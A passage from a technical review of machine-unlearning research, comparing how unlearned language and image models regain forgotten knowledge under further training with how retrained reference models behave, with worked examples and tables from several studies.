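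Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, used MUSE's BBC news articles. The mean teacher algorithm changes a model gradually, keeping it close to a running average of its earlier versions. Klochkov then fine-tuned the unlearned model on Magpie-Pro, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table compares the results with the scores of the original model and the stand-in reference. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

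| Score | Original model | Reference | Unlearned model | Unlearned model after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about forgotten articles | 64.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| Exact wording of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| MMLU | 40.0 | not reported | 33.2 | 40.8 |

The score on the forgotten articles rose by 17.9 points, most of the way back to the original model's score. Klochkov argues that the instruction data are unlikely to overlap with the news articles, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

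The main text reports no run in which the reference was trained on the same instructions. If its score had stayed at 33.1 after such training, the excess recovery would be the full 17.9 points, and Klochkov's conclusion would be well supported. If its score had risen to about 51, the excess would be zero, and instruction tuning would simply have made both models better at answering questions about the news. If it had risen to 40, the excess would be 11 points, so the conclusion would hold, but the unlearned model would have retained less knowledge than it seemed to.

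A large rise in the reference is unlikely, given the other rows of the table. MUSE divided the news articles at random, so a general improvement in question answering should raise the scores on both sets, but the score on the retained articles rose by only 2.2 points. That score had less room to rise because it was already within four points of the original model's, but this also means the unlearned model could still answer questions about the news. Klochkov is therefore probably right that some knowledge remained, although the table cannot show how much.

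Even the missing run would not completely separate retained knowledge from repair. The unlearned model's MMLU score rose by 7.6 points during instruction tuning, which suggests that the tuning repaired general damage. The reference would have had no such damage to repair. As a further control, Klochkov could apply the same unlearning method to the reference until its MMLU score fell by a similar amount, and then fine-tune it on the same instructions. Any rise in its score on the forgotten articles would show how much repair alone can contribute.

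## When the unlearned model regains knowledge and the reference does not

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran the control missing from Klochkov's experiment, but on image classifiers. They fine-tuned both the unlearned classifiers and the retrained reference on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100% with several unlearning methods, while the reference stayed just below 50%.

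The researchers avoided language models because the boundaries of a piece of knowledge are hard to define, a model's score depends on how a question is phrased, and a model may infer facts it never read. With photographs, the forget set is a list of files and accuracy is easy to measure. Training a small classifier from scratch took only about three hours, so the researchers could train a true reference.

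### Images that a model has to memorise

The main experiment used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The forget set was the 500 least typical airplane photographs, a tenth of that class. Siddiqui and colleagues chose them using published scores for how reliably models classify each image without having trained on it. They trained the original model for 300 passes through the data, ran each unlearning method for 100 passes, and then usually fine-tuned for 10 passes at a low learning rate.

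Circuit breaking, training on random labels, and SCRUB failed most clearly. SCRUB pushes a model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. All three methods came near the reference's accuracy after unlearning, then rose to almost 100% after fine-tuning. The researchers report the same pattern with a larger network and on two other image datasets.

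SCRUB would have passed a snapshot comparison. A simple membership inference attack was right 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB model and 52.2% of the time on the reference, compared with 50% for guessing.

The reference's accuracy stayed flat because the chosen images were atypical, and a model usually classifies such images correctly only if it has memorised them. The reference had already made 300 passes through the retain set, so ten more taught it little, and nothing in that set helped it classify an airplane that looked unlike the others. When the researchers chose typical or random airplanes instead, the reference classified nearly all of them correctly before any fine-tuning. The unlearned models behaved similarly, so there was no contrast to observe.

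Siddiqui and colleagues also added up to 100 forgotten images to the fine-tuning data and tested the models on the rest. The reference improved slightly when the forgotten images were all airplanes, but not when they were 500 atypical images from all ten classes, presumably because those had less in common. Many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100% accuracy.

The closest equivalent in a language model is the recovery of TOFU authors' full names by Yoon and colleagues, but their main experiments had no retrained reference. The full contrast, in which the unlearned model regains knowledge and the reference does not under the same retain-set training, therefore comes from experiments on images.

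The fine-tuning images were ones the original model had trained on, and the recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned a SCRUB model on test images instead.

### Distance from the original weights

The methods that resisted recovery best had moved the weights furthest. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the original model's weights and the unlearned model's. The distance was small for SCRUB, circuit breaking and random labels, and larger for methods that penalise large weights.

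They also looked at the models that lie on a straight line between the two:

θ(a) = (1 − a) · θ_original + a · θ_unlearned, for a between 0 and 1.

Accuracy collapsed partway along the line from the original model to the retrained reference, but not along the line from the original model to the one produced by SCRUB. A plausible explanation is that the original weights fit both the retain set and the forget set. If unlearning has moved the model only a short way from those weights, training on the retain set can move it back, restoring its accuracy on the forget set.

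To test the idea, the researchers designed methods that increase the distance. The simplest adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The table compares it with fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Figures are percentages of images classified correctly, and "recovery training" is the later fine-tuning on the retain set.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forgotten images, before recovery training | Forgotten images, after | Test images, before | Test images, after |
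|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 93.79 | 93.71 |
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.50 | 99.28 | 92.52 | 93.37 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.75 | 66.14 | 88.23 | 92.80 |
| Noise | 1 | 43.50 | 61.07 | 84.49 | 90.14 |
| Noise | 10 | 52.75 | 61.38 | 86.27 | 89.86 |
| Noise | 100 | 45.75 | 58.59 | 85.97 | 89.64 |

Noise worked after one pass, while weight decay needed 100. Even the resistant models regained 9 to 24 points. Some of that gain was repair, because their accuracy on test images also rose. But repair alone should leave a model near the reference, and these models ended at 59% to 66%, so some influence of the forget set probably remained.

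The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. At 100 passes, most methods took about two and a half hours, nearly as long as retraining.

Distance is a better guide to how well a model resists recovery than the drop in accuracy along the line. CBFT, one of the new methods, was designed to create such a drop and did so, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted recovery less well than the noise method. However, noise also damages the network, and training on the retain set then has to repair it. The experiments do not separate the effect of distance from the effect of this repair.

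### Matching the reference's outputs in a language model

Perhaps these methods failed only because they approximated the reference badly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with language models that matched the reference almost perfectly. (They are not the team that built MUSE.)

They pretrained 100-million-parameter models in two settings. In the first, the original model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the Korean was the forget set. The reference, which they call the oracle, trained only on the English. In the second, the forget set was multiplication and division problems, and the retain set was addition and subtraction problems. For this setting, the reference trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems, for the same number of steps as the original.

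The researchers then trained the original model to copy the reference's outputs on both the retain set and the forget set. Training one model to imitate another is called *distillation*, and the imitating model is the student. For each position in a text, the quantity to minimise was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p_ref(t) · log[p_ref(t) / p_student(t)],

summed over every possible next token t. It is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. A second student with the same architecture started from random weights and copied the same outputs. In both settings, the divergence fell to nearly zero.

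All three models then trained on the forget set for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that started as the original model relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the reference. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the reference's speed. The order was the same at every learning rate.

This comparison isolates the effect of the starting weights. Both students had the same teacher and training objective, and both ended with nearly the teacher's outputs, but only one started from weights trained on the forget set. Its head start must have come from those weights, and comparing outputs on the retain and forget sets would not have revealed it. Imitating the reference's answers more closely would not have removed the head start, because the imitation was already almost exact.

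The continued training used the forget set itself, so the evidence is the difference in how fast the models learned it. The experiment does not show that Korean would return during further training on English. The forget set was also an entire language or two arithmetic operations, far more than the few documents in a typical deletion request.

The student that started as the original model had also trained longer in total than the other two, and longer training might speed up later learning in general. A useful control would be a second reference that trains for as long as the original model and then learns to copy the first reference's outputs. If this control also relearned slowly, longer training could not explain the head start.

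Lee and colleagues next replaced the perfect teacher with ordinary unlearned models. They used three unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized network. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the reference. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was already poor, scoring only 62% on the retained problems and still solving 6.8% of those it was meant to forget.

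Starting from random weights requires nearly as much computing as training a new model. A cheaper version, UNDO, only partly erases the unlearned model before distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise and β sets its size. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 it is completely random. Higher values of α made relearning slower and distillation longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the retrained reference did, with 60% to 80% of the computing.

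These results are the closest the two studies come to extending the weight-distance finding to language models, since both approaches gain resistance to relearning by moving the model away from its original weights. The gains were less clear in a more realistic test, where the researchers used UNDO to remove dangerous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's general-knowledge score fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled for too short a time, on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

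### How one update can end the agreement

Two models can compute the same answers in different ways, and further training acts on the computation as well as the answers. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) makes this exact for networks whose last layer is linear. Such a network first computes a list of numbers φ(x), the *features* of the input x. The last layer, or *head*, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a score.

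Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two forgotten examples, and that the score measures support for the correct answer, with a target of 1. The reference and the unlearned model start with the same scores. Someone then trains only the head for one step on x₁, using squared error (½(score − 1)²) and a learning rate of 1. The numbers below are invented.

| | Retrained reference | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
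| Features of x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Features of x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Head before the step | (0.5, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Scores of x₁ and x₂ before | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Head after the step | (1.0, 0.7) | (1.0, 0.5) |
| Scores of x₁ and x₂ after | 1.0 and 0.7 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

The error on x₁ is 0.5, so the step adds 0.5 times the features of x₁ to the head. In the reference, x₁ and x₂ share no features, so the score of x₂ does not change. In the unlearned model, their features overlap with an inner product of 0.6, so the score of x₂ rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, although the step trains only on x₁. A snapshot comparison one step earlier would have shown no difference between the models.

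Proposition 3.1 covers any number of examples. Let K(i, j) be the inner product of the features of examples i and j. Let η be the learning rate, gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of example i, and dᵢ the list of differences between the two models' scores after one step on example i alone. If the models agreed on all the examples beforehand, and no gᵢ is zero, then

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖² / (η² ‖gᵢ‖²) = Σᵢⱼ [K_ref(i, j) − K_unl(i, j)]².

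In the example, the step on x₁ contributes 0.3² / 0.5² = 0.36. A step on x₂ would instead start from an error of 0.3 and separate the two models' scores for x₁ by 0.18, contributing 0.18² / 0.3² = 0.36. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.72. The inner products differ by 0.6 in two places, so the right side is also 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. The models stay in agreement after every such step only if all their inner products match.

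Under the proposition, the models will disagree, but either could score higher. If the features of x₂ in the unlearned model were (−0.6, 0.8), with the head adjusted to give the same starting scores, the same step would lower the score of x₂ by 0.3. A difference after further training therefore does not necessarily mean that the unlearned model retained knowledge. Two references trained from different seeds can also have different features, and their scores would then diverge in the same way, so a fair test needs several references.

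Language models usually have a linear last layer too, and the algebra holds for them when someone trains only that layer. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, a case the proposition does not cover. All the experiments in this paper use images.

### When retraining learns something new

Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case where, however small the forget set is, the original model is not simply the reference with a little more knowledge, so unlearning cannot be treated as subtraction.

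In their artificial dataset, each example has a *shortcut*, a number that gives away the label, and two other numbers. In the retain set, the label is positive when those two numbers have the same sign, and the forget set reverses this rule. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data. Its two numbers are scaled up and those in the retain set are scaled down, so that each forget example has 99 times as much influence as a retain example on which version of the rule the model learns. There are 99 times as many retain examples, so the two influences cancel exactly and the original model learns only the shortcut.

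Once the forget set is removed, none of the remaining data contradicts the rule, so the retrained model learns it and relies on the shortcut very little by comparison. To match the reference, an unlearning method would have to teach the original model a rule it never knew.

The paper proves that training on random labels for the forget set does not match the reference, even when combined with fine-tuning on the retain set. The strength of the shortcut relative to the rule approaches (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the forget set's share of the data. When ε is 1%, this limit is 49.5, whereas in the reference the ratio approaches zero. Gradient ascent eventually matches the reference, but under some conditions it takes almost as long as retraining. The exact cancellation makes this dataset unusual, so the theorem shows that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

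To look for similar changes in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small image model, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and removed 20 of them. They defined features as patterns of activation that recur across 20 training runs. The retrained reference lost some of the original model's features and gained about as many new ones. None of the eight unlearning methods closely reproduced the reference's features on the forgotten images.

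They then froze each network and trained a new head on it to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained reference got 90.3% right. The weakest unlearning method, random labels, got 75.5%, and most of the others fell between 78% and 86%. Methods that lacked more of the reference's features usually did worse.

This loss looks more like damage from unlearning than a failure to learn something new. The original model had none of the features that appear only after deletion, yet it still scored 89.7%. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would change without the forget set, also scored 89.7%, but it had barely unlearned anything and classified all the forgotten images correctly.

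An intervention gives stronger evidence that the missing features matter. For SalUn, which changes only the weights most important to the forget set, the researchers added the missing features back to the frozen network. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a second task with pets, while adding random features did not.

Another test measured how easily the forgotten classes could be recovered. The researchers trained new heads on the retain set plus half of the forgotten images, then tested them on the whole forget set. The larger a method's feature mismatch, the further its accuracy was from the reference's, in either direction. The original model and influence unlearning were exceptions. Their features were close to each other's, and the forgotten classes were easy to recover from both.

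Snapshot scores can miss large differences between an unlearned model and the reference. Representation Unlearning, which edits the features directly, was the closest of the eight methods to the reference on the three standard accuracy measures. But it had the largest feature mismatch on the forget set and, after partial relearning, one of the largest accuracy gaps.

Training a new head on the retain set alone would not have shown any of this. Every method, including influence unlearning, scored 0% on the forgotten classes in that test because the head had no examples from which to learn to predict them. Retain-set training worked as a test for Siddiqui and colleagues because their retain set still contained other airplanes. When the forget set is an entire class, the test has to include some forgotten examples for both the unlearned model and the reference.

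### Internal representations and the reference

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned image classifiers with ten references from different seeds. They removed the whole airplane class from CIFAR-10 and measured internal similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA uses the same inner products as Proposition 3.1, after subtracting the average features:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √[Σᵢⱼ K(i, j)² · Σᵢⱼ L(i, j)²],

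where K holds one network's inner products and L the other's. A value of 1 means that both networks see the same pattern of similarities among the images.

The researchers also froze each network and trained a new head, called a *linear probe*, on labelled images of every class, including airplanes, to see whether the network's features still separated airplanes from the rest. Finally, they fine-tuned the networks on five airplane photographs and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on airplane test images.

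| Model | CKA with the references, on airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes (%) | Passes to reach 90% | Accuracy on other classes at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 | 98.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Retrained reference | 0.800 | 45.1 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) | 36–58 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2 | 25–35 (3 of 3) | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70.2 | 15–16 (2 of 3) | 77–78 |
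| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0 | 4–5 (3 of 3) | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7 | not reached (0 of 3) | not applicable |

All four unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on airplanes to zero or almost zero. The SSD and POUR-D models then relearned the class sooner than any reference did and kept far more of their accuracy on the other nine classes, as latent retention would produce. The SCRUB model relearned it even sooner, but its accuracy on every other class fell to zero. A model that labelled every image "airplane" would have the same scores, so SCRUB's speed is weak evidence of retained knowledge.

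Amnesiac's results are the reason not to treat distance from the reference as a measure of retained knowledge. Its features were by far the least like the reference's, yet it did not relearn the class in any of its three runs. As with the activations that Khan and colleagues measured, a large distance may only mean that unlearning has disrupted the network. Relearning tests help distinguish disruption from retained knowledge, but three runs per method are few.

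Probe results also need to be compared with the reference. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that probes could recover much of the accuracy that unlearning had apparently removed. After random-label unlearning of one CIFAR-10 class, the model classified none of that class correctly, but a probe on its features got 92.5% right, close to the original model's 94.0%. They conclude that many methods mainly disconnect the classification head from features that still distinguish the class.

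The same probe got 77.4% right on the retrained reference, which had never trained on the class, so only the remaining 15 of the 92.5 points are evidence of retention. For one CIFAR-100 class, the reference's probe scored 85.2%, above both the random-label model's 79.0% and the original model's 75.0%. A probe trained on labelled examples can separate many unfamiliar classes using only general visual features. The probe results of Gao and colleagues and Yong and colleagues come only from images, but a probe on a language model would also need to be compared with one on a retrained reference.

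## Why a clean language model also gains forget-set knowledge

A language model that never trained on the forget set can still score higher on it after more training. Suppose the forget set is a single document saying that Mary's native language is French. The reference model, retrained without that document, gives her native language as English. It is then trained on an article saying that Mary grew up in Lyon, went to a French school and writes her books in French, and it now answers "French". Its forget-set score rises because the article implies the answer, even though its weights held no earlier memory of the fact to recover.

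Mehri and Schütze (2026) use a similar example in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They call this kind of inference *statistical generalisation*, because it relies on a rule that is usually true but has exceptions. Someone could grow up in Lyon speaking Portuguese at home. In *entailment*, by contrast, the new fact must be true if the old ones are. If John lives in Tokyo and Tokyo is in Japan, then John lives in Japan.

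*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that training on the retain set alone may teach a clean model something about the forget set. The paper adds that successful unlearning may then be impossible, because removing the forget set may damage knowledge of the retain set, and training on the retain set may bring the forgotten knowledge back. That conclusion is right if success means the model never regains the knowledge, but if success means matching the retrained reference, the unlearned model is allowed to gain whatever the reference gains.

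### Four causes of a rise

A clean model may simply learn the format of the test. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 21 multiple-choice tasks, one at a time. They reduced every question to the right answer and one wrong one, and excluded test questions that also appeared in the training data. Test accuracy still rose in almost every task. The researchers suspect that such fine-tuning adapts a model to the task without teaching it new abilities. They compared the probabilities of the two options instead of having the model write an answer, so learning a format involves more than learning to reply with a letter.

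A model may also learn which kinds of answers are usually correct. In some tests the longest option is often the correct one. Few little-known authors have had a book turned into a film, so "no" is usually the right answer when a question asks whether one has. A model that picks up these patterns will answer more questions correctly without knowing anything about a particular author.

To infer a particular fact, as in Mary's case, the model must have learned how schooling and native language are usually related, and it must have been trained on some text about Mary.

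The new text may also state the forgotten fact outright. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on TOFU in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*. Their retrained reference had a ROUGE score of 0.381 on the forget set, meaning that its answers contained about 38% of the words in the correct answers, in the same order. When they added 400 paraphrased forget-set examples to the retain set, the reference scored 0.559. It had now trained on the facts, though not on any forget-set item in its original wording. The difference between the original model and the reference shrank from 0.53 to 0.21.

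Only two of these causes, learning the usual answers and inferring facts, are generalisation. *Generalisation-induced recovery* is a rise from either one in a model that never saw the forget set. Learning the format doesn't count because it teaches the model nothing about the forget set, nor does reading the facts outright, which is ordinary learning.

### A worked example with four answer options

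Take an invented test of four-choice questions about the forget set. A clean model's expected score is

score = v · [s + q·p + (1 − s − q) · g].

Here v is the share of questions to which the model gives a valid answer (one of the four options). New text states a share s of the facts outright, and we assume for simplicity that the model learns all of these. It can infer a further share q, and gets those right with probability p. It guesses on the remaining questions and is right with probability g.

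Before further training, the model has none of the tested knowledge and gives a valid answer to only 60% of the questions. Its other responses ramble or leave out the answer letter. The table shows its score after different kinds of further training.

| What the model has learned | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 × 0.25 | 15% |
| The format | 1 × 0.25 | 25% |
| The format and the usual answers | 1 × 0.35 | 35% |
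| The format, and how to infer 40% of the facts with 70% success | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.25 | 43% |
| The format, the usual answers and the same inferences | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.35 | 49% |
| All of these, plus 20% of the facts from text that states them | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.35 | 62% |

Of the 28-point rise from 15% to 43%, 10 points come from the format alone. A researcher who did not check for valid answers would credit all 28 to inference.

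A test can also miss knowledge that the model has gained. Suppose the model learns to make the inferences but still gives a valid answer only 60% of the time. Its score is 0.6 × 0.43, or about 26%. A model that has learned the format but no facts scores 25%. A test of ordinary size could not distinguish these scores, although the first model can infer 40% of the facts and the second can infer none.

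A researcher can reduce the effect of the format by comparing only the probabilities of the four options, which makes every answer valid. Zhang and colleagues found that this doesn't remove the effect completely. It also helps to train another copy of the clean model on questions in the same format about an unrelated subject and measure how much its score rises. To measure the effect of usual answers, the researcher can add questions in the same style about people who do not exist. A model that beats chance on those must be using a pattern in the answers or a hint in the questions.

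A model's score can depend as much on how it has to answer as on what it has learned. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes a way of restoring knowledge that nearly returned a model to its base accuracy when the test took the most probable letter, but helped little when the test used the text of the answers. Hu and colleagues found a similar difference after using RMU to unlearn dangerous science. Further training raised multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%. GPT-4's average grade for the model's written answers, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose only from 1.9 to 2.2, because the model mostly repeated the same token. Both results concern models that had seen the material, but a clean model's score could depend on the test in the same way.

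### Facts that no other text can reveal

Some facts can't be inferred from anything else, and on those a clean model should never do better than guessing. Let Y be the correct answer to a forgotten question and Ŷ the clean model's answer. Ŷ depends only on the question, the model's training data, including any further training, and random choices such as the order of the examples. If none of these carries any information about Y, then

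Pr[Ŷ = Y] = Σ_y Pr[Ŷ = y] · Pr[Y = y] ≤ max_y Pr[Y = y].

The sum is over the possible answers y. With four equally likely answers, every term has Pr[Y = y] = 0.25, so the result is exactly 25% whatever the model does, regardless of its size or the length of the run. If one answer is correct 46% of the time, a model can score 46% by always giving that answer, so "guessing" has to mean the best strategy for someone who knows the usual answers but not the facts.

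Scores vary around this level by chance. The highest score Deeb and Roger's clean model reached on random birth years was 31.2%, or 49 of 157 questions. Guessing would get about 39 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4. A score of 49 would be slightly unusual for a single measurement, but less so for the highest of several.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues on lists of first names shows the difference between a clean model and one that has seen the data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to recite the lists, in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark", and then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they trained it on the same lists cut off just after "Anthony". When the original lists contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of this training brought "Mark" back on every test prompt. When the pair had appeared only once, it never came back. As a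 control, they trained the base model on the cut-off lists, and it scored 0% before and after. A clean model can't learn the pair from those lists because the name Anthony gives no clue that Mark comes next.

A random birth year is much like a memorised image label, such as the labels of the atypical airplane photographs on which Siddiqui and colleagues' reference model did not improve.

Ordinary facts about the world depend on one another, and many documents mention them. A new article can be about a person in the forget set and supply the piece of information the reference was missing, such as where Mary went to school. Another photograph of an airplane can improve an image model's general idea of an airplane, but it gives the model no information about a particular photograph in the forget set.

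### Direct evidence from clean language models

There is very little direct evidence of language models recovering forgotten facts through generalisation. Nobody appears to have trained a retrained language model further on text from which it could infer those facts, then reported how much inference raised its score.

The existing clean controls showed no clear gain. Hu and colleagues tested book titles, first names and novel passages, and O'Brien and colleagues asked biology questions after training on Wikipedia articles.

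These controls are not evidence against the effect. Hu and colleagues chose targets that a model could not learn from the further training, to show that any rise in score came from knowledge left in the unlearned model. An exact title or the next sentence of a novel is nearly independent of everything else, so by the argument above, a clean model's score should stay flat. The Wikipedia articles were mostly about other subjects. Hu and colleagues report no clean control for their test on background biology, where a clean model might well have gained.

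*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. It further trains a "gold" model, presumably the retrained one, and several unlearned models for one pass through different mixtures of text, including the forget and retain sets together, each set alone, and paraphrases of the forget set. Training on both sets together brought back the most, while single sources and indirect substitutes brought back little. But the measure is extraction strength, which depends on how much of the beginning of a text a model needs before it can reproduce the rest. A model could infer that Mary's native language is French and still be unable to reproduce the sentence that states it, so this measure would miss most inferred facts.

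Lu and colleagues trained their reference model further on the forget set itself, which tests only how fast a model learns answers stated in the text. The reference resisted relearning more than a model unlearned with their own method, DareU, which rewards answers that a classifier does not trace to the forgotten data. The DareU model resisted relearning more than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

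Each model's gain was plotted from its own starting point. The reference started at 0.381, while the model unlearned with gradient ascent started at zero and wrote only gibberish. Part of that model's gain would therefore come from relearning to write coherent text, so the difference between its gain and the reference's overstates how much forget-set knowledge it had kept.

### What ordinary fine-tuning runs can reveal

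When a researcher fine-tunes a stand-in reference on the retain set, each saved checkpoint is a clean model partway through its training. Testing these checkpoints on the forget set would take almost no extra compute and would show whether training on the retain set teaches the model anything about the forgotten items.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tracked such a run in *FIT to Forget*. Their benchmark has 600 items that GPT-4o invented, split equally among personal information, creative text of the kind that copyright protects, and harmful claims such as rumours. They divided the items at random into a forget set and a retain set. When they fine-tuned on the retain set alone, accuracy started low and improved steadily. They interpret this as a sign that the base model had not been trained on the material before. The gap in accuracy between retain-set and forget-set items widened at first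 and then levelled off.

The gap between the two scores can stay constant because both have stopped rising or because both are rising together. The clean model is improving on the forget set only in the second case, and that improvement might come from GPT-4o's stock phrases, which a random split spreads across both sets. Testing whether the model is learning the facts would require a separate forget-set score that counts only the words carrying them.

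The same paper measures unlearning with a score that depends on how the researcher treats such a gain:

forget degree = max(0, 1 − |F/F_ref − 1|).

F is the unlearned model's score on the forget set, and F_ref is the reference model's score. Suppose both are 0.30 after unlearning, so the forget degree is 1. Further training then raises F to 0.36. If the researcher keeps F_ref at 0.30, the forget degree falls to 0.8 and the method seems to have partly failed. But if the same training would also have raised F_ref to 0.36, the forget degree should still be 1.

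On TOFU, fine-tuning on the retain set seems to change the ROUGE score very little. Maini and colleagues measured 0.36 for Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues built their reference models from the chat version of Llama-2-7B and measured 0.381 when fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights and 0.341 when it changed all the weights. The comparison is rough because the two studies also differ in other details.

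A gain in facts would barely change the ROUGE score, however. Lu and colleagues give an example question about which of Edward Patrick Sullivan's books best shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The correct answer names *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*. The reference model invented a title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, but put it in a sentence very like the correct one. Fourteen of the 38 words in the correct answer appear in the same order in the model's answer, and most of those 14 were already in the question. The answer therefore gets a ROUGE score of 0.37 despite naming the wrong book, almost the same as the model's average over the whole forget set.

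The probabilities that the reference assigns to the correct answers are more informative. Lu and colleagues found that these probabilities varied widely across the forgotten questions, and argue that the right probability for each question depends on how well the retain set explains the answer.

### A clean model inferring facts it never read

The best evidence that language models can make such inferences comes from research that isn't about unlearning. Mehri and Schütze take something a pretrained model has already learned, such as which continent each place is in, and assign each continent a random animal. Europe might get the crab and Asia the zebra. They then fine-tune the model on sentences about an invented novel in which each place's emblem is its continent's animal, so Paris has the crab and Tokyo the zebra. The sentences never mention continents, and they leave out some places,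 such as Munich. If the model answers that Munich has the crab, it must have inferred this, because the answer isn't in its training text.

In unlearning terms, the held-out places and their animals are the forget set, and the fine-tuned model is a clean reference. The scoring also excludes most other causes of a gain. The researchers compare only the probabilities of the animals in use, so a model can't gain by learning to give a valid answer. They also compute accuracy separately for each animal and average the results, so knowing the most common answer doesn't help. With five continents, a model that always answers "crab" scores 20% even if most of the places are in Europe.

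They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 open models of 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but success on the held-out examples depended heavily on the relation. To find out why, Mehri and Schütze looked at how each model represented the original facts before fine-tuning. They took the model's activations at the last token of a name such as "Paris", reduced them to a list of 16 numbers z, and trained a linear probe to predict the continent:

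probabilities of the continents = softmax(Wz + b).

The probe learns the numbers W and b, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probe never used the held-out places.

The more accurate the probe was for a relation, the better the animal version of that relation generalised. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92, and it remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers, the number of training examples, how often the names occur in pretraining text, and how accurately the model could state the original facts. The probe also helped explain the mistakes. When a fine-tuned model wrongly gave Munich the zebra, which stands for Asia, Asia was more likely to be among the probe's top answers for Munich than among the pretrained model's top answers when asked directly.

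A model may therefore know a fact and still be unable to use it to infer others. Mehri and Schütze call a fact *inert* if the model can't use it this way and *active* if it can. So in the four-choice example, q, the share of facts a clean model can infer, depends on the model as well as on the text. A researcher can't estimate q just by checking that the reference model knows the relevant background.

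The study measures correlations, so it does not prove that this way of storing facts causes the generalisation. The artificial relations also have fewer exceptions than most real ones. Every European place has the crab, but not everyone who grows up in France is a native French speaker. Finally, the models made their inferences during a first round of fine-tuning, while the question for unlearning is what a finished reference model gains from a later round.

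### Clean image classifiers can gain too

Image classifiers can also gain accuracy on a class they have never seen. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore a removed class without using any images. They kept the network's features fixed and fed random vectors directly into its last layer. They used the vectors that the layer most confidently assigned to each remaining class as examples of that class. They relabeled the least confident ones as the forgotten class, then retrained the last layer on all of these vectors.

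The paper's analysis gives a condition under which one training step helps. Let μ_S be the average of the relabelled vectors and μ_F the average features of real images from the forgotten class. The relabelled vectors raise the forgotten class's expected lead over another class j on those images if

μ_S · μ_F + r_j > 0,

where r_j corrects for an approximation in the derivation. When r_j is small, the two averages only have to point in broadly the same direction. The network need not have trained on the class for that to happen. Images of an unfamiliar class may well fall between the classes that the network knows, where its confidence is low, and relabelling low-confidence vectors could then capture them.

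Dehghani and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on three image datasets and three kinds of network. Several of the unlearned classifiers substantially recovered the removed class, but only some of them recovered it more than a reference model retrained without that class. The paper therefore reports each model's result relative to the reference, since recovery alone could come from features that would suit any new class.

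The flat reference of Siddiqui and colleagues is consistent with this, because atypical photographs have little in common, while a whole class shares structure that general visual features can pick out. For both images and language, what a clean model gains depends on how much the forgotten material has in common with everything else.

### Where a clean language model should gain

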